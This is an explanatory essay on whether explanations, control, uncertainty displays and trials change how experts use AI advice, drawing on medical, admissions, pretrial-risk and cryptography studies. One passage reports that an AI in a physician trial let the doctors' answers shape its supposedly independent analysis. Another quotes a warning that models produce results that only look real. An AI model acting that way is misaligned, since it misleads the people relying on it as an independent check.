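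Evidence on both sides can still mislead people if it all comes from the same model. For one house in the experiment by Le and colleagues, every feature favoured a medium price, and the evidence against a high price was strong. All the participants who saw this evidence chose the medium price, but the house had sold for a high one. A sepsis policy learned from confounded data could mislead doctors in the same way.

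A second opinion from another AI or from other people can reduce this overreliance in some situations, according to work by Lu and colleagues cited by Buçinca and colleagues. Bansal and colleagues had a similar result when they showed people a model's two most likely answers. In a study of fact-checking, people accepted fewer of a language model's wrong verdicts when it gave reasons why a claim might be true and why it might be false.

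All three methods give people a reason to consider an answer other than the one the model recommends. The contrastive explanations in the exercise experiment also mentioned another answer, but mainly to explain why it was inferior. A dissenting explanation, which gives the best case against the recommendation, would therefore probably protect people better than one that supports it. Buçinca and colleagues suggest going further by having two conversational agents debate, one arguing for the AI's choice and the other for the choice a person would probably make, but they did not test this.

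They also suggest showing contrastive explanations only when the AI is confident. This would help only if the AI's confidence were a good guide to its accuracy. Le and colleagues easily found houses for which their model was confident and wrong, and used three of them.

Asking people to decide before they see any advice may lead experts in particular to reject good advice along with bad. Le and colleagues cite two studies of radiologists and report that those who gave their own reading first were less likely to use an AI's advice, even when the AI was more accurate.

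Explanations can reveal a fault in the model. In the war game, the reward charts showed that the agent predicted large penalties for harming its own side, even when it was attacking an enemy. It had learned these values when it still occasionally acted at random. Eight of the 124 participants noticed the fault. All eight were among the roughly half of participants who had seen the charts, so most people who saw the charts missed it.

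### How many of the participants were experts

About 1,280 people took part in the experiments on exercise, house prices, the war game, the green square and the maze. The researchers did not select any of them for expertise in the task. The kitchen managers were also online workers. Only the four grandmasters were experts who already had strong ideas about the decisions they faced.

Lay people may be easier to teach than experts. Most participants in the exercise experiment had little reason to prefer resistance training to pilates, and their unaided answers were usually wrong. An intensive-care doctor who wants to give fluid has a medical argument for it, has probably seen it work, and may know something about the patient that the model does not. An explanation that corrects a lay person's guess may therefore fail to change the doctor's mind.

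Experts may also be harder to mislead. In the Columbia University study described earlier, bad advice with a convincing rationale misled lay people but not physicians. But Buçinca and colleagues cite research suggesting that experts often rely on AI much as other people do. They add that nobody knows whether experts working in their own field would learn from an AI the way their participants did.

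Some evidence suggests that doctors would welcome contrastive explanations. Buçinca and colleagues cite interviews and design work by Jacobs and colleagues, in which clinicians wanted a system to explain why its choice differed from established guidelines. But the sepsis doctors' opinions of explanations had no clear relation to how they used them, so a stated preference is weak evidence that contrastive explanations would change decisions.

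The doctors in the sepsis experiments had their own treatment plans, but the explanations did not address those plans. In the exercise experiment, the explanations addressed people's likely answers, but none of the participants were experts. A tool that could give experts explanations that address their own hypotheses already exists for skin cancer. *Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes a web application that, like Miller's prototype, shows the evidence for and against whichever diagnosis a doctor selects. In tests on 140 images, its underlying models were about as accurate as the ordinary image classifiers they were built from. The researchers left evaluation with doctors to future work.

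## What moves experts besides explanation

Explanations barely changed what doctors prescribed in the sepsis experiments, so perhaps explaining a model's reasoning adds little. On this rival view, experts change course when they have evidence that a policy works, some control over how they use it, or a way to check its output themselves.

Medical practice gives the view some support. Doctors prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder because trials show that it works, although nobody fully understands how. The clinicians who wanted a randomised trial of the AI Clinician were asking for the same kind of evidence. They had reason to prefer a trial to an explanation, because even a badly confounded policy can come with a convincing explanation.

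However, evidence that a model performs well has not always been enough to win people's trust. In the 2015 experiments on algorithm aversion, people lost confidence in a model even after seeing it beat a person. The clinicians who read personality tests knew how accurate the formula was and still overrode it too often. The rival view therefore depends heavily on control and checking.

### Control over the output

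*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could alter its answers. In the first experiment, 288 people predicted how 20 real high-school students had ranked on a mathematics test, and earned more for accurate predictions. They could use a statistical model that was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. The instructions described the model's data and typical error but gave no reasons for individual predictions.

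In one group, participants chose between their own predictions and the model's unchanged predictions, and 32% chose the model. In a second group, participants could adjust each of the model's predictions by up to 10 percentiles, and 76% chose it. In a third, they could replace any 10 of the model's 20 predictions, and 73% chose it.

The amount of control hardly mattered. In a second experiment, with 816 people online, 47% chose the model when they could not change its predictions, compared with 71% when they could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, 71% for 5 percentiles and 68% for 2. Most people adjusted the predictions by less than they were allowed to. Those allowed 10 percentiles moved them by 5 on average.

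In a third experiment, people used the model, learned how large their errors were, and then made a second round of predictions. Those who could choose limited adjustment in the second round predicted more accurately than those who could choose unlimited adjustment, mainly because they stayed closer to the model. People who had been free to adjust the model in the first round were more willing to use it unaltered in the second (30%, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to accept it). Having control may have improved their opinion of the model, but they had also received feedback on their own predictions, which the other group had not made.

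In a further experiment, the option to adjust predictions raised the share of people who chose another person's predictions from 21% to 41%, and the share who chose a model's from 46% to 69%. Control seems to make people more willing to commit to any imperfect source of advice, human or algorithmic.

These participants were lay people, and Dietvorst and colleagues say that research with professional forecasters would be especially informative. Half of the clinicians in the first sepsis experiment negotiated with the model's advice, which suggests that experts also like to adjust. But a small adjustment won't satisfy a doctor who thinks the patient needs a different drug, and many actions, such as a turn at a junction, can't be adjusted slightly.

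For such policies, an organisation could give each expert a limited number of overrides, as in the third group. Experts would then have to save their overrides for the cases where they felt surest. But the limit could also stop them from correcting real errors, and Dietvorst and colleagues warn that tight limits may reduce accuracy when people have important information that the algorithm lacks.

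### One score where two were possible

Experts might also respond better to a model that shows how uncertain its output is. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, found that a single score can hide a great deal of uncertainty. They trained two models to predict which applicants a selective American university would admit. The models used the same method and kinds of information, but one was trained on a single year of past decisions and the other on two.

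The two models were about equally accurate. On one set of past applications, they ranked a randomly chosen admitted applicant above a randomly chosen rejected one 87% and 88% of the time. But when they scored 19,545 new applicants from 1 to 10, they gave different scores to 73% of them. Those scores differed by about two points on average.

For each applicant, the researchers chose at random which of two models' scores the admissions officers would see. If the scores swayed the officers, applicants should have been admitted more often when the officers saw the higher of the two. The admission rate was 0.42 percentage points higher in those cases, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

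The result rules out only effects larger than about one percentage point. The university admitted about 4% of the applicants whose scores differed, so a one-point effect would still have mattered to them. Lee and colleagues also cannot tell whether the officers ignored the scores or used them but discounted small differences. The university had presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, and the officers had recommendation letters that were not part of the models' input.

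The experiment is good evidence that an unexplained number has little influence on experts who have plenty of other information. It did not test the effect of displaying uncertainty, because the officers saw only one score and had no sign that another model would have disagreed. Seeing both scores might have helped them decide when to rely on their own reading of the file. It might also make an override easier to defend, since mock jurors were more lenient towards radiologists when the jurors knew how often the AI was wrong.

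### Before or after the expert's own view

Whether experts form their own view before or after seeing advice could matter as much as the advice's content. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, trainee general practitioners in Germany typically described working out their own diagnosis first and then using a language model to check it. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded."

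*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders in a randomised trial with 70 American physicians. The physicians diagnosed written cases based on real patients, gave evidence for and against each diagnosis and proposed next steps. One group could use a version of GPT-4 from the start. The other first answered with ordinary reference sources, then saw the AI's view and could revise their answers.

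Physicians who started without the AI scored 75% before they saw its view and 82% afterwards. Those who had the AI from the start scored 85%, which was not significantly better. But on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, they scored 8.9 percentage points higher than the physicians who started without it (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

Physicians changed answers they had already committed to. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Fourteen of the 43 physicians in this group never asked the AI a follow-up question, but all 14 revised something.

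The trial may support the rival view, but the AI did more than offer a second opinion. It compared its diagnoses with the physician's, pointed out where they differed and commented on both, which is close to an explanation that addresses the expert's own hypothesis. Every physician in the second group saw these comments, so the trial cannot show whether the comments or the disagreement alone changed their answers.

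The second opinion may not have been independent either. Everett and colleagues instructed the AI to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers, but in the transcripts, those answers appeared to influence its analysis. The AI is a poor check on the physician's view if its own analysis shifts towards that view.

Physicians who see the advice first may be more likely to accept it because they have no earlier answer to defend. If so, they would also be more likely to accept bad advice. In this trial, the AI alone scored at least as well as the physicians who used it, so accepting its suggestions was usually a good idea.

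### Advising only when it is likely to help

A system can also give advice selectively. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) asked 1,096 people online to estimate the risk that real defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release. Everyone made an estimate first. In one group, people then saw the risk algorithm's estimate only if a second model predicted that it was likely to be more accurate than their own.

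The researchers trained the second model on 6,250 estimates that people had made in an earlier experiment. They knew what each defendant had gone on to do, so they could label every case by whether the person or the algorithm had been closer.

The table compares this group with four others. The score is 1 minus the Brier score, the measure of error in the house-price experiment, so higher is better.

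| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Advice accepted | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 0.719 |
| Always | 30.5% | 0.770 |
| At random times | 68.3% | 0.755 |
| When the second model expected it to help | 73.5% | 0.781 |
| Whenever it really was more accurate | 72.3% | 0.825 |

People accepted advice more than twice as often when it appeared only some of the time. Most of that increase occurred even when the timing was random, so people may pay more attention to rare advice. Good timing mattered more for accuracy than for acceptance. People who saw advice at random times accepted most of it but scored lower than people who always saw it, probably because they missed useful advice.

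People who saw the advice only when the second model expected it to help wrongly classed fewer defendants as risky than people who always saw it (23% against 38%), but they missed more of the defendants who did break the terms (51% against 42%). A court would have to decide whether that was an improvement.

The method would be hard to apply to a treatment policy, because hospital records do not show how patients would have done under the other treatment.

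Experts also stop using tools for reasons unrelated to any particular recommendation. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a four-week trial in *Nature Medicine* of an AI system in a busy emergency department. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but doctors' use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks.

Each extra hour on shift reduced the odds that a doctor would open the system by 28%. At that rate, a doctor with a two-in-three chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a one-in-eight chance eight hours later. Use also fell from week to week. Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue, but tiredness during a shift does not explain a decline across weeks unless the shifts grew longer. Patients' length of stay averaged 4.9 hours with or without the system, so the doctors may have decided that it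 was not worth their time.

Doctors were more likely to use the system for radiology consultations, so they had not rejected it altogether. But late in a shift, doctors will have the same difficulty with any explanation that takes time to read.

### An attack that anyone can run

A clear recent example of experts accepting an unwelcome result from an AI comes from cryptography. HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a way to prove that a message or file is authentic, designed to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for an American government standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model, working with a researcher who did not specialize in that kind of cryptography, found a much faster attack in about 60 hours.

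The attack uses a symmetry in HAWK's mathematical structure that nobody had exploited before. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, it cuts the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the published code should take about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. The older estimate was 67 million times as much work and would take the same server roughly 28,000 years.

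Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June 2026 and published it on July 28. PostQuantum.com reported in September that the designers withdrew the scheme on July 29, so they had had weeks to consider the attack.

A sceptical cryptographer could see that the attack worked without trusting Claude or following its reasoning. Anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys, as the specialist blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) points out. HAWK's designers had also provided a weakened version for people to attack, which helped settle in advance what would count as a demonstration.

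Claude's other main result that week was much harder to check. It was a faster attack on a shortened version of AES, the standard method for encrypting data. The attack still needs about 2⁸⁹ operations, so nobody can test it by running it, and experts have to examine the argument instead. Claude found it in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. Cryptography Engineering warns that models are even better at producing results that only look real than at producing real ones. A persuasive explanation is therefore weak evidence until somebody has checked it.

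The HAWK designers, however, must have relied partly on explanation when they withdrew the whole scheme. Running the code proves only that the smallest version is weak. The larger versions are still impractical to attack, and the evidence that they are weaker than the designers believed is a mathematical argument.

They were also well prepared to understand it. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and a human researcher reached similar results later the same week. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, said HAWK could still be secure, but would then be too inefficient to compete with other schemes.

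### The proof an expert can reasonably demand

A cryptographer can reasonably demand to see a key recovered, because a single successful attack can refute the claim that a signature scheme is secure. One patient's outcome cannot settle whether a treatment policy saves lives, so no equally decisive demonstration can exist for a doctor who demands one. The closest equivalent is a randomised trial.

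Such a trial has to be large. Suppose that 25% of patients die under usual care and the policy would reduce this to 22%. The usual formula for the number of patients in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two death rates. The value 1.96 sets the usual 5% threshold for significance, and 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The result is about 3,100 patients per group, or 6,300 in all.

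This assumes that doctors in the policy group follow every recommendation. If they follow only half, and the benefit is also halved, the difference shrinks to 1.5 percentage points and the trial needs about 25,600 patients. Doctors who will not follow a policy until a trial proves that it works can therefore make the trial much harder to complete. They could reasonably refuse to use an untested policy in their ordinary work but agree to follow it in a trial, provided they could override recommendations they considered dangerous.

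The systematic review *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* includes a study of 6,848 American pneumonia patients in which the adjusted odds of death within 30 days were 38% lower with a decision-support system. The review's 15 studies of prediction and decision support had mixed results, which tended to be better when hospitals had built the AI into their normal work than when it only sent alerts.

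In another study from the review, covering 20,506 patients, a model prompted clinicians to discuss serious illness with particular patients. The share of patients with a recorded conversation rose from 3.4% to 13.5%. A well-placed prompt can apparently change what clinicians do, although they may never have objected to these conversations.

Experts in other fields can often demand more evidence, because testing is easier. The aluminium company tested its pricing models on real orders in eight working days. A delivery firm could assign routes at random for a few weeks and compare the times. When testing is this easy, couriers or salespeople have good grounds for refusing to rely on a policy until their employer has tested it.

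### From the average to the single case

A successful trial would show that patients do better on average when doctors use the policy, but a doctor has to treat one patient, who may differ from the average in a way that matters. Similarly, evidence of overall accuracy supported the two admissions models about equally, so an officer could not use it to decide which score to believe when one model gave an applicant a 4 and the other a 7.

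A policy can also pass a trial and still harm an identifiable group. For example, a hypothetical policy that gives more fluid than usual could help most patients but harm those whose hearts are too weak to cope with it.

| | Share of patients | Deaths under usual care | Deaths under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong heart | 80% | 23% | 18% |
| Weak heart | 20% | 33% | 38% |
| All patients | 100% | 25% | 22% |

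A doctor who sees on an ultrasound scan that a patient's heart is weak should override the policy, unless the policy already accounts for this. The trial's overall result does not show whether it does, but an explanation of the individual recommendation could. Such information helped people forecast demand in Balakrishnan and colleagues' experiments.

The average still determines how good a reason the doctor needs to override the policy. Suppose the doctor relies on a bedside sign instead of a scan, and the sign appears in 90% of patients with weak hearts and 30% of those with strong ones. Among 1,000 patients, 180 with weak hearts and 240 with strong hearts have the sign. Overriding the policy for all 420 would prevent nine deaths in the first group and cause 12 in the second, a net increase of three deaths, even though the doctor is right that fluid is dangerous for weak hearts.

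To avoid this mistake, the doctor needs to know whether the policy used any measure of heart function and how patients with the bedside sign fared in the trial. The model's developers can answer the first question by explaining the recommendation. The second again requires outcome evidence, this time only for patients with the sign, and the trial may have included too few of them to give a clear answer.
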